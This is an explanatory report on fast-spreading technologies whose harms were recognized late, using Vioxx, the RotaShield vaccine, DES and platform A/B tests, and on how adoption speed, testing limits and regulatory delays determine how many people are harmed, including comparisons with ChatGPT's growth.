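# Rapidly diffused technologies whose harms were recognized late

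## Background: fast adoption and the stages of recognizing a harm

Some technologies spread to millions of people within a few years, and people recognize their harms only after most of the use has happened. Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller from the American drug company Merck, is a standard example. Over 80 million people worldwide took it while it was on sale from May 1999 to September 2004, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (rofecoxib is the drug's generic name). Merck then withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. People now have the same worry about social media and AI chatbots and, in a more mundane form, about household goods that makers sell by the million and later recall.

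Some delay in recognizing harms is unavoidable, because some side effects appear only after large and varied populations have used a product for a long time, and no test before release can fully replicate that. But some of the delay occurs after somebody already has evidence. Distinguishing the two requires dating each stage in recognizing the harm.

### Four dates and three delays

The history of a harmful product has four dates that matter most:

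- Release is the point at which the public can first get the product.
- Detection is the point at which a signal exists that someone could have acted on. A signal is information suggesting that a product may cause a harm, strong enough to justify investigation.
- Acknowledgement is the point at which the maker or a regulator publicly accepts that the product causes the harm, or probably does.
- Reduction is the fall in harm that follows a warning, redesign, recall, withdrawal or limit on use.

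Three delays separate a product's release, the detection of its harm, the acknowledgement of that harm, and its reduction. The detection delay runs from release to detection, and its length depends mostly on how hard the harm is to see. The acknowledgement delay runs from detection to acknowledgement, while people dispute or withhold the evidence. The reduction delay runs from acknowledgement until the harm falls, which can take a long time if the product is already in many homes. The stages don't always follow this order, since a maker may fix a product without acknowledging the harm.

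Setting any of these dates takes judgment, and detection is the hardest to date. A doctor may publish a report on a single patient years before anyone runs a study with a comparison group. A company may see a sign of harm in its own data that outsiders learn of much later, perhaps through a lawsuit. So the first case report, the first internal finding and the first adequate evidence are different events, and a writer who wants the maker to look slow will be tempted to pick the earliest as the date of detection.

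The dates for Vioxx in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* show how much the date of recognition depends on the stage chosen. In June 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received the results of a trial called VIGOR, in which 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The first explanation was that naproxen had protected the heart. Warnings about heart attack and stroke were added to the Vioxx label in April 2002. In September 2004 another trial, APPROVe, found a higher risk with Vioxx than with a placebo, and Vioxx was withdrawn that month.

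If VIGOR counts as detection, the detection delay is 13 months and the acknowledgement delay is 22 months (to the label change) or 51 months (to the withdrawal). If detection instead requires a placebo comparison, the detection delay is 64 months and there is practically no acknowledgement delay. The total is the same either way, but the choice determines whether the lost time is blamed on the science or on the people who held the results. By the definition above, detection falls in June 2000 at the latest, because a regulator then had data showing a fivefold difference in heart attacks, which is enough to justify investigation even if naproxen might explain it.

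Hindsight can also lead people to date the detection of a harm too early. In *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, complains that critics judge the early decisions of social media companies with knowledge that nobody had at the time. The piece is about regulation, but the complaint also applies to some extent to detection dates. Many warnings turn out to be wrong, and anyone who searches the records already knowing the answer will find the correct warning and overlook the wrong ones around it.

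Release can be hard to date. Facebook opened in February 2004, but only to Harvard students. OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 but keeps replacing the underlying model. In July 2026 it released three versions of a new one, GPT-5.6, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If a harm arrives with an update, the delay in recognizing it should arguably be measured from that update. As for reduction, a withdrawal notice does not always end a drug's use immediately: *Responding Rapidly to FDA Drug Withdrawals* cites evidence that patients keep taking some drugs for a time after they leave the market.

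### Exposure, background rate, relative risk and latency

Suppose 100,000 people each use a new product for one year. Their exposure, which is the number of users multiplied by the time each used it, is 100,000 user-years (or patient-years for a medicine). Suppose also that 2 in every 1,000 similar people who do not use the product have a heart attack each year. At this background rate, 200 of the users would have had heart attacks without the product. If 300 users have heart attacks, the relative risk, which is the rate among users divided by the rate among comparable non-users, is 300/200, or 1.5. The product has caused 100 extra heart attacks, but nobody can tell which 100 by examining the 300 patients.

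Suppose the harm were instead a rare liver failure with a background rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, and the product again caused 100 extra cases. Doctors would expect one case among the users and see about 101. The relative risk would be about 100 instead of 1.5, and somebody would probably notice within months.

Latency is the time between a person's exposure and the appearance of the harm in that person. If the product in the example causes heart attacks only after two years of use, the first year of data will show 200 heart attacks and a relative risk of exactly 1, and the product will look safe. Latency also means that equal numbers of user-years can carry different risks. 400,000 people using the product for three months and 20,000 people using it for five years both add up to 100,000 user-years, but with a two-year latency only the second group will come to any harm.

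In the APPROVe trial, patients with no history of heart disease had 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* applies that rate to Vioxx's 80 million users and estimates a possible 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. The estimate works only if ordinary users took the drug for about as long as the trial's patients did, and many probably did not. According to a Senate Finance Committee document, 20 million Americans reportedly took Vioxx, but only some 2 million people were taking it when it was withdrawn, according to *Responding Rapidly to FDA Drug Withdrawals*. Most users had stopped by then, some of them perhaps after a few weeks.

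The latency, which was disputed, determines how much this reduces the 1.3 million. APPROVe showed the added risk after 18 months of treatment. Two years later, New Hampshire Public Radio's *Data* (2006) reported that data obtained by the broadcaster NPR showed a higher risk even in patients who had taken the drug for short periods. If that is right, the estimate is less inflated than it looks.

### Reference classes

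Forecasts about a new product usually start from older products. A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one, and choosing different cases can change the forecast substantially.

Suppose that three of six hypothetical products caused sudden accidents, and the harm was acknowledged 1, 1 and 2 years after release. The other three caused slow diseases, and acknowledgement took 5, 10 and 20 years. A forecaster who uses the median will expect a delay of one year if they think a new product resembles the first three, and ten years if they think it resembles the last three. Pooling all six gives 3.5 years, a delay that none of them had. Choosing between these estimates requires an argument about which features of a product make its delays long or short. Without that argument, the safety record of transport, where crashes are easy to see, may or may not be a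 good guide to products that harm people slowly.

A second problem is that the cases were listed because they caused harm, so they can't show how often new products do. About 4% of new drugs are eventually withdrawn because of serious effects that the trials before approval missed, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. A forecaster estimating the chance of such a withdrawal should therefore start near 4%, not at the 100% that a list of Vioxx and other notorious products would suggest. Such a list can still help estimate how long people take to discover that a product does serious harm and act on it.

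People already disagree about which class AI belongs in. *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, groups it with social media because the two share five attributes: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in (the difficulty of leaving for a rival) and monopolization. ITIF calls the comparison a false equivalency. The two sides partly address different questions. The five attributes mostly concern business incentives. They help predict how a company is likely to behave once it has evidence of harm, and therefore the acknowledgement and reduction delays, but they are little help in predicting how hard the harm will be to detect. ITIF mainly argues that people disagree about what early regulation of social media should have aimed at, and that regulation often backfires. Even if both points are true, the delays of social media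 could still be a decent forecast for AI. It may also be wrong to look for a single class, since a chatbot could resemble a medicine in its detection delay and a social network in its acknowledgement and reduction delays.

### How fast each product spread

The simplest common measure of adoption is the number of years from release to a given number of users, but "user" means something different for every product in this report.

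The best long series for cars counts vehicles, not people. The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) begins with 8,000 automobiles in the United States in 1900. The total passed 1 million in 1913, 20 million in 1927 and 100 million in 1973. A registered car may carry a whole family, so more people were exposed than these totals suggest. But cars were on the road before 1900, so they took somewhat longer to reach each total after their release than the series suggests.

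Vioxx reached 20 million Americans in at most five years and four months, counting anyone who ever took it, even once. That is a generous definition of a user, but automobile registrations took 27 years to reach the same number.

Social media companies count accounts that are active within some window of time. Facebook's *One billion* (2012) dates the network's 50 millionth user to October 2007, its 100 millionth to August 2008 and its billionth monthly user to September 14, 2012, eight years and seven months after launch. BNN Bloomberg's report gives Facebook six years, which cannot be right because it reached 500 million only in July 2010. A shorter window gives a much lower count. Facebook averaged 584 million daily users in the month it had 1.01 billion monthly ones, according to The Next Web's *Facebook passes 1.01 billion monthly users* (2012). Instagram took 92 months to reach a billion,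 according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

OpenAI counts ChatGPT's users weekly. Its regional figures treat a user as active if he or she has sent a message in the past seven days (*How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026). This is stricter than a monthly count, and the measures differed widely early on. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* has ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in around two months, while on the weekly count it took about a year. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. The closest match to Facebook's billion is an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT had a billion monthly users in May 2026, three and a half years after launch, as reported in Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly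 active users in record time*. The weekly count passed a billion in August and stood at 1.2 billion by late September, according to The News in Data.

| Product | Clock starts | Years to 20 million | Years to 100 million | Years to 1 billion | What one "user" is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (US only) | 1900 | 27 | 73 | not reached | a registered automobile |
| Vioxx | May 1999 | 5.3 or less (US only) | not reached (over 80 million worldwide in 5.3 years) | not reached | a person who ever took it |
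| Facebook | February 2004 | under 3.7 | 4.5 | 8.6 | an active account, monthly for the billion |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | under 0.2 | about 0.2, or about 1 on the weekly count | 3.5 monthly, 3.7 weekly | an account or device that sent a message in the period |

Forty-four months after their launches, Facebook had about 50 million users and ChatGPT had about a billion.

These counts are approximate. *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* notes that OpenAI concedes it counts some people twice, for instance when they use several devices without logging in. Company figures can also be well above outside estimates. In May 2026 Google announced 900 million monthly users for its Gemini assistant, while Sensor Tower estimated 662 million. Errors of this size matter when ranking rivals but hardly affect a comparison with cars.

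The number of users also doesn't measure how much each person uses the product, which for a medicine would be the dose. OpenAI reports that people on individual ChatGPT plans send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, so exposure measured by amount of use has grown faster than the number of users. The data exclude everyone under 18, so they can't be used to estimate the exposure of children and teenagers.

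How quickly a product spreads also depends on where a company puts it. Meta AI, the assistant Meta built into WhatsApp and Instagram, reached a billion monthly users in 20 months by the company's own count, less than half the time ChatGPT took. Users did not have to seek it out because it appeared in apps they already had on their phones.

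## How a delay turns into harm when use is growing

The worked examples so far held the number of users steady. If the number is growing, a year of delay late in a product's spread does far more harm than a year near its start.

Suppose a product starts with N0 users and grows exponentially at a rate g, so that after t years it has N0 × e^(gt) users. Suppose also that it has a hazard h, meaning that it causes h cases of harm per user-year on top of the background rate. Multiplying the total exposure so far by h gives the harm:

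people harmed by time t = h × N0 × (e^(gt) − 1) / g

The growth rate g is 0.693 divided by the doubling time in years, so a product whose users double every six months has a g of 1.386.

Suppose a product starts with 1 million users, doubles its users every six months, and harms 1 in 10,000 users a year. After two years it has 16 million users and has harmed about 1,080 people. After three years it has 64 million users and has harmed about 4,540 people, about three quarters of them in the third year. If the number of users had stayed at 1 million, the three-year total would have been 300. When use grows exponentially, about half of all exposure to date falls within the most recent doubling time, so each further doubling time of delay roughly doubles the total harm.

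### Count-limited delay

Some harms come to light once enough cases have accumulated. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* describes one common threshold for a drug signal, which requires at least three case reports and meeting statistical conditions. Such a delay is count-limited, meaning that it ends when a certain number of cases exists, however long that takes.

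If regulators need 10 reports to detect a harm, and doctors and users report 5% of cases, the product will have harmed about 200 people by the time the tenth report arrives. Faster growth makes that report arrive sooner but doesn't change the number of people harmed by then. In the example above, the product reaches 200 cases after 0.96 years if its users double every six months, after 1.25 years if they double yearly, and after two years if their number stays constant.

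In August 1998, the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began investigating on May 27, 1999, after nine reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment of the bowel folds into another. By July 7, a national reporting system had received 15 reports, according to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. Twelve of the 15 infants had symptoms within a week of a dose, so the time between dose and symptoms added almost nothing to the delay. CDC recommended postponing further doses in mid-July, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

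CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* estimates one or two extra cases of intussusception per 10,000 infants vaccinated. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June 1999, in a course of up to three, so between 500,000 and 1.5 million infants had received the vaccine. That implies roughly 50 to 300 extra cases. If uptake had been twice as fast, the same reports would probably have arrived in about half the time.

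RotaShield also shows that the number of reports needed to detect a harm depends on how often the condition occurs anyway. CDC calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have had intussusception by chance in the week after a dose, and the number of reported cases was no higher than that. CDC acted because it knew that the reporting system missed many cases, and because early data from Minnesota and from a Californian health care provider suggested a higher rate in recently vaccinated infants. Neither data set was conclusive; in the Californian data, the relative risk in the first week was 5.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 50.

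When the harm is a common condition, many more people can be harmed before the excess is detectable. Suppose the background rate is 2 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year, as before, the product adds 1 per 10,000, and doctors report 5% of all heart attacks among users. The number of reports varies randomly by roughly the square root of the number expected. The excess reaches three times that variation only after about 36 million user-years, when the product has harmed 3,600 people instead of 200. The growth rate still changes only the date this happens, which is 2.8 years after release if the number of users doubles every six months and 4.7 years if it doubles every year.

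### Calendar-limited delay

The length of other delays doesn't depend on how many people use the product. A harm may take years to appear, a trial may have to follow its patients for three years, and a lawsuit or a new regulation takes time to complete. Faster growth during these delays multiplies the harm.

Suppose three more years pass between the tenth report in the example and an effective remedy. The table gives the results.

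| Number of users | Years to tenth report | People harmed by then | Further people harmed in the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 million | 2.00 | 200 | 300 |
| Doubles every year | 1.25 | 200 | 2,400 |
| Doubles every six months | 0.96 | 200 | 17,100 |

The risk per user-year is the same in all three rows, but the fastest-growing product harms more people because far more use takes place before anyone acts. Shortening the delay from three years to two would prevent about 13,100 of the 17,100 further cases for that product, but only 100 of the 300 for the product that isn't growing.

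The two delays also interact. If doctors reported 10% of cases instead of 5%, the tenth report on the fastest-growing product would arrive after 100 cases, four months earlier. That would spare 100 people before detection. The three-year delay would also begin with 2.4 million users instead of 3.8 million, so about 6,300 fewer people would be harmed during it. Better reporting of a fast-growing product therefore prevents much more harm after detection than before it, as long as the decision takes the same time.

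Latency also means that some users have already incurred harm that nobody can see yet. Suppose each case appears exactly two years after the use that caused it. By the time 200 cases have appeared, a product whose users double every six months has already caused about 4,080 more, which will appear over the next two years even if everyone stops using it that day. The figure is about 1,030 if users double yearly and 200 if their number stays constant.

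It can be unclear which sort of delay a harm involves. The APPROVe trial of Vioxx was meant to treat 2,600 patients for three years, according to the cardiologists Karha and Topol. Merck maintained that most of the risk was in patients who had taken the drug for much longer than 18 months. If so, the delay was largely calendar-limited, and enrolling ten times as many patients would not have made the heart attacks happen sooner. Curt Furberg, a critic of Merck's analysis, told New Hampshire Public Radio that it was unscientific to divide up a three-year study this way and that the whole period should count. If the risk began early, a larger trial might have detected it early, and at least some of the delay was count-limited.

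Deciding to act on evidence of harm can take longer than gathering it. According to Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner*, Joseph Ross and his colleagues later pooled 30 trials of the drug in the order they finished. They found that the data gave strong grounds for concern by December 2000, almost four years before Vioxx was withdrawn. Because they pooled the trials afterwards, their analysis can't show what anyone had concluded at the time. But if the trials already provided enough evidence to act, more patients taking Vioxx would mainly have meant more harm before the withdrawal.

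Fast adoption is therefore most damaging when a harm takes a long time to appear or people take a long time to decide what to do about it. When a harm appears within days and a regulator can act on it within weeks, fast adoption may cause few or no extra cases.

### Whether slower adoption helps

Economists disagree about whether to slow AI adoption while society learns about the risks, in large part because they assume different kinds of delay.

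Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that learning depends only on time. In their model a new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If the disaster does come, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. Their illustration uses a 20% initial probability of a disaster, an expected wait of 20 years if it is coming, and a 50% chance that an industry cannot switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology's productivity (not its number of users) grows faster, because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage. The parameters are very uncertain, as they acknowledge, so the direction of the result is more informative than the 40 years.

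Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that only use reveals harm. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 60% chance of also doing damage of 2 in each. Full adoption in the first period reveals whether it is harmful. The expected value of the first period is 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2. But there is a 40% chance that the technology proves safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, which adds 0.4. Without discounting, full adoption is therefore worth 0.2 overall, even though the technology is more likely than not to be harmful. This result requires that society can stop using the technology once it learns of the damage. If it can't, Gans finds that even a planner who expects the technology to be beneficial should adopt it more slowly.

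Gans's assumption fits RotaShield well. Acemoglu and Lensman's fits a harm that takes years to appear, although they concede that early adoption may in practice make learning easier. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both, and for side effects that emerge only after a technology has been in wide use for long enough. Those side effects would not show up in a large, short rollout, a small, long one, or the two together. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend limiting how much a technology can scale up in each period, with the regulator revising the limit as evidence arrives. They prove that such a limit gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly how its interests differ from society's. Their proof assumes that nobody can reverse the scaling-up, which is truer of some products than of others, such as vaccines,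 whose sales a regulator could pause within weeks.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that regulators choose between releasing an algorithm immediately and first testing it in a sandbox, a restricted trial whose results they would use to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In the formula, a sandbox keeps N0 small and g close to zero while time passes. A calendar-limited delay therefore causes little harm, but a count-limited delay lasts longer.

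### Limits of the model

No product grows exponentially for long. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 200 million in August 2024 to 800 million in October 2025 (문, 2026, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, on the Korean news site iNews24). The number doubled every seven months in that period, then took almost a year to grow by another half. Saturation shrinks the differences in the table. If the product in the example could never have more than 20 million users, the three-year delay would harm about 4,800 more people at the fastest growth rate. That is twice as many as with yearly doubling, compared with seven times as many when there is no limit on users. Once a product is saturated, each further year of delay adds the same amount of harm.

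The hazard may also differ between users or change with continued use. RotaShield raised the risk of intussusception 20- to 30-fold in the two weeks after the first dose and 3- to 7-fold after the second, with no increase after the third. The harm therefore depended mainly on the number of new recipients, and would have nearly stopped when new vaccinations did. Early data will overstate future harm if the people most at risk adopt a product first, and understate it if they adopt it last.

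People may also learn to use a product more safely. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) illustrates adaptation to a new risk with the rise and fall of pedestrian collisions in the United Kingdom, and attributes the fall in deaths partly to speed limits. But the number of cases keeps rising unless the hazard per user falls as fast as the number of users grows. If the hazard halves every year while users double every six months, annual cases still double every year. In the first example, halving the hazard every year reduces the three-year total from 4,540 cases to about 1,010.

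The formula also omits the benefits that people lose when a regulator acts early. According to the CDC, rotavirus killed about 20 children a year in the United States but an estimated 600,000 worldwide. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) reports that many public health experts still wanted to evaluate RotaShield in developing countries after the American withdrawal, but some of those countries were reluctant to test a product that had left the US market, and the evaluations never took place. The paper also cites an estimate that a later rotavirus vaccine prevented 663 deaths and caused two among the children born in Mexico in one year. The later vaccine was safer than RotaShield, but even with ten times as many deaths from intussusception, it would have caused 20 deaths and prevented 663. Withdrawing RotaShield was reasonable for the United States,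 but it may have done great harm to children elsewhere.

Lost benefits grow in the same way as harms, so wrongly stopping a useful product for a year loses more benefit if its use would have been growing quickly. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

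Some harms are not proportional to the number of users. If a harm depends on contact between users, as harassment on a social network does, it may grow with the number of possible pairs, which is roughly the square of the number of users. If users doubled every six months, cases would then double every three. Other harms may need only a single user. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Multiplying user-years by an average hazard is a poor way to estimate a harm of that kind, since one case could kill a great many people whether the product had a million users or a billion.

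## What testing before release can and cannot find

If a test finds a harm before release, the public never has to suffer it. But most tests are too small or too short to find anything except common harms that appear quickly.

### When nobody in a trial is harmed

Suppose n people take a new drug in a trial and none has liver failure. If the drug causes liver failure in a proportion p of users, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the trial rules out only rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

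*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons, who might otherwise think an operation is safe because they have not yet had a disaster with it.

If 3,000 people take the drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, ten million users would have 10,000 liver failures. The true rate may also be zero, since 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate. Only people who took the drug count towards n, so if half of the 3,000 received a placebo, the limit is 1 in 500.

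The same arithmetic shows how large a trial must be to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. For RotaShield, with its one or two extra bowel obstructions per 10,000 infants, the trial would need 15,000 to 30,000 vaccinated infants.

### When the harm is already common

If a condition is common, researchers have to compare users with non-users. Suppose 5 in 1,000 people have a heart attack each year and a drug doubles that to 10 in 1,000. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

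n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

Here p1 and p2 are the rates without and with the drug. The 1.96 comes from the usual convention of accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.005 and 0.010, the formula requires about 4,700 people in each group, followed for a year. Researchers would expect about 23 heart attacks in the group without the drug and 47 in the group with it, and one such trial in five would still miss the difference.

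A trial of a drug that raised the risk by half would need about 15,600 people in each group. If the trial of the first drug lasted only six months, it would need about 9,400 in each group.

A trial of 3,000 people would probably miss a doubling of the heart attack rate, even though it would cause 50,000 extra cases a year among ten million users, five times the number of liver failures in the earlier example. If heart attacks never occurred without the drug, 600 users would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm this frequent.

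### The trials behind drug approvals

The FDA relies most on pivotal trials, which mainly test whether a drug works. Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, examined the pivotal trials of 273 drugs from three periods. In 2015–2017, the median trial had 467 patients and lasted 24 weeks, and the median number of patients who received the new drug was 279. If 279 patients took the drug that doubles heart attacks for 24 weeks, on average about 1.3 of them would have one, compared with 0.6 if the drug were harmless.

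The FDA can consider several trials together, but even the combined trials for each approved use of a drug had a median of only 816 patients. About 46% of approved uses had at least one pivotal trial that lasted six months, and 36% had one that lasted a year. These trials were larger and longer than those of 1995–1997, when the median was 277 patients and 11 weeks. But the share of approved uses whose pivotal trials all lacked a comparison group rose from 4% to 17%. Researchers can estimate a relative risk from such trials only if they take a background rate from another source.

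Companies also give a drug to people outside the pivotal trials. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted everyone who received at least one dose of a drug before the European Union approved it. The median was 1,787 people for drugs approved in 2011–2023, and 333 for those treating rare diseases.

A 1994 international guideline recommends that drugs for long-term use in conditions that are not life-threatening be tested in at least 1,000 people, including 300 who take the drug for six months and 100 who take it for a year. It gives no reason for these numbers. Bouwman and colleagues found that 54% of long-term drugs for more common diseases met the six-month recommendation, but the true share may be higher because the public documents gave no usable figure for most of the rest. The low minimums are a bigger problem,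 because trials in which only 100 people take a drug for a year could miss a harm that affects 3% of long-term users.

| People who used the product in testing | Highest rate consistent with no cases | Possible cases among 1 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the guideline's minimum for a year of use) | 1 in 33 | 30,000 |
| 279 (median treated group in a US pivotal trial, 2015–2017) | 1 in 93 | 10,800 |
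| 1,787 (median EU drug, excluding rare diseases) | 1 in 600 | 1,700 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9,772 (median EU vaccine) | 1 in 3,300 | 300 |

These limits hold only if the harm appears while researchers are watching and they recognize it. It is therefore not very surprising that nearly a third of the drugs the FDA approved in 2001–2010 later had a safety event such as a new warning, according to MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common in FDA-approved drugs*.

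The FDA has been approving drugs based on fewer trials. The mean fell from 3.4 per approval in 2016 to 1.4 in 2024, when 69% of approvals rested on a single trial, according to Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*. In February 2026 two FDA officials, Prasad and Makary, made a single trial the agency's stated default in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. They accept that a second trial cuts the chance of a useless drug passing from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they argue that knowledge of how a drug acts in the body can now provide much of the same assurance, that reviewers can examine one trial more closely than two, and that the FDA will collect better data after approval. The FDA's later draft guidance also makes one trial plus supporting evidence the default, according to *FDA Revises Draft Guidance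 on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Latham & Watkins.

Most of that argument is about whether drugs work. For finding harms, the number of trials matters less than the total number of patients and how long researchers follow them. Zhang and colleagues found that the median number of pivotal trials per approved use fell from two to one between the mid-1990s and 2015–2017, while the total number of patients hardly changed. So the new default need not make harms harder to find, as long as companies make the remaining trial larger. If they don't, dropping one of two typical trials would raise the limit from about 1 in 190 to 1 in 93, though even the two trials together would probably have missed a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000.

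### Patients the trials leave out

Drug trials commonly exclude pregnant women, people with serious kidney or liver disease, and people taking medicines that might interfere with the new drug. These exclusions protect vulnerable patients and make the results easier to interpret, but doctors may later prescribe the drug to people in some of these groups.

Suppose a tenth of a drug's eventual users have kidney disease, and the drug seriously harms 1 in 100 of them and nobody else, or 1 in 1,000 of all users. A trial that excludes kidney patients will find no cases even if it has a million participants. The rule of three sets a limit on the rate of harm only for people like those in the trial, and only for the way they used the drug. Zhang and colleagues note that doctors eventually use some drugs for much broader purposes than the FDA first approved.

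### Harms that take decades to appear: DES

Between 1940 and 1971, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic estrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that 2 to 4 million women received it. In 1971 researchers linked DES to a rare cancer of the vagina and cervix in the daughters of women who had taken it. About 1 in 1,000 of these daughters developed the cancer, roughly 40 times the usual risk, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*. Cases peaked at age 20, with a second, smaller peak at 42.

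An ordinary trial of DES would have followed the mothers until they gave birth. It would have missed the cancer that appeared in their daughters about 20 years later.

Researchers ran a trial of DES in Chicago in 1951–1952, and *Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Risk of Breast Cancer* describes a later follow-up of 693 mothers who had taken part. The trial was too small, as well as too short, to reliably detect the cancer in daughters. If all 693 mothers had taken DES and half had daughters, then at 1 case per 1,000 daughters there would be about a 70% chance that none developed the cancer, even if researchers had followed every daughter into middle age.

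But DES also caused much more common harms. The National Cancer Institute reports that 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility by age 45, compared with 15% of unexposed women. By the formula above, about 85 women in each group would be enough to detect that difference. The Chicago trial probably had enough daughters to show it, but they first had to grow up and try to have children, so the delay in finding this harm was calendar-limited.

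Early studies could show that DES did not work, and several did in the 1950s. Doctors then prescribed less of it but did not stop. Narayan and colleagues note that US law required evidence of safety from 1938 but did not require well-controlled trials of effectiveness until 1962. If regulators had demanded such trials of DES at the start, they might have prevented most of the cancers even if no one suspected the risk. Preventing unsuspected harm is an underrated benefit of testing whether products work. A drug that does not work can only do harm, and a trial can often show that it does not work long before the harm appears.

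Even a very short treatment may need years of follow-up, because some harms take a long time to appear. A more recent example is Picato, a gel for a skin condition called actinic keratosis, which the EU approved in 2012. The trials included 1,165 people, none of whom used the gel for more than three days, according to Bouwman and colleagues. Picato left the market in 2020 after evidence linked it to skin cancer.

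### Consumer goods

Manufacturers can sell most consumer goods in the United States without prior approval. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission sets mandatory rules for some products and relies heavily on voluntary industry standards for others. Manufacturers of children's products must also have an outside laboratory test those products against the applicable safety rules.

Tests before release look for known hazards. A laboratory can check whether a toy has parts small enough for a child to choke on. That check would not reveal that two small, powerful magnets, if swallowed, can attract each other through the walls of the bowel and perforate it. Laboratory tests can also miss injuries that depend on how people use a product at home, for example when they put a baby to sleep in a seat meant for short periods of play.

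The rule of three applies to objects as well as patients. If a maker runs 100 heaters and none catches fire, up to 3% of its heaters could still be dangerous. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a million heaters will cause 100 fires, but the maker would have to test about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Engineers can do better by running a few heaters hotter and longer than any customer would, or by examining how the parts fail. Stress tests work best for the kinds of failure engineers have thought of, though, and drug companies have no equivalent they could ethically try on patients.

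### Feature testing on online platforms

Unlike drug companies, online platforms can easily find a million people for a trial, but they usually don't measure the outcomes that would reveal harm.

In a typical experiment, often called an A/B test, a company gives a new feature to a random group of users and leaves the others with the old version. After a week or two, it compares how much time the two groups spent on the platform, how often they came back, or how many posts they shared. Randomization makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in use probably comes from the feature. If use went up, the company tends to release the feature more widely.

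These experiments can be extremely sensitive. With a million users in each group, two weeks would be enough to detect a rise of about 30% in a condition that affects 5 in 1,000 people a year, provided that the company knew which users had it, which it usually doesn't. Its records might show that a teenager was watching videos at 2 a.m., but not whether they were depressed or failing at school. Worse, if the feature harms people by keeping them awake, the harm will show up in the results as increased use, which the company may count as a success.

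A company could fill part of this gap by surveying both groups about their sleep or mood, but a two-week experiment will still miss a harm that takes a year to develop. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a feature makes 1% of users much more anxious and the rest slightly happier, average mood may improve.

Even a long experiment with good surveys would miss some harms. The group with a new feature and the group without it both use the platform, so comparing them can't show whether the platform as a whole is harmful. The groups can also affect each other. If the feature encourages people to post cruel comments, their friends in the other group will read those comments too, and the difference between the groups will understate the damage.

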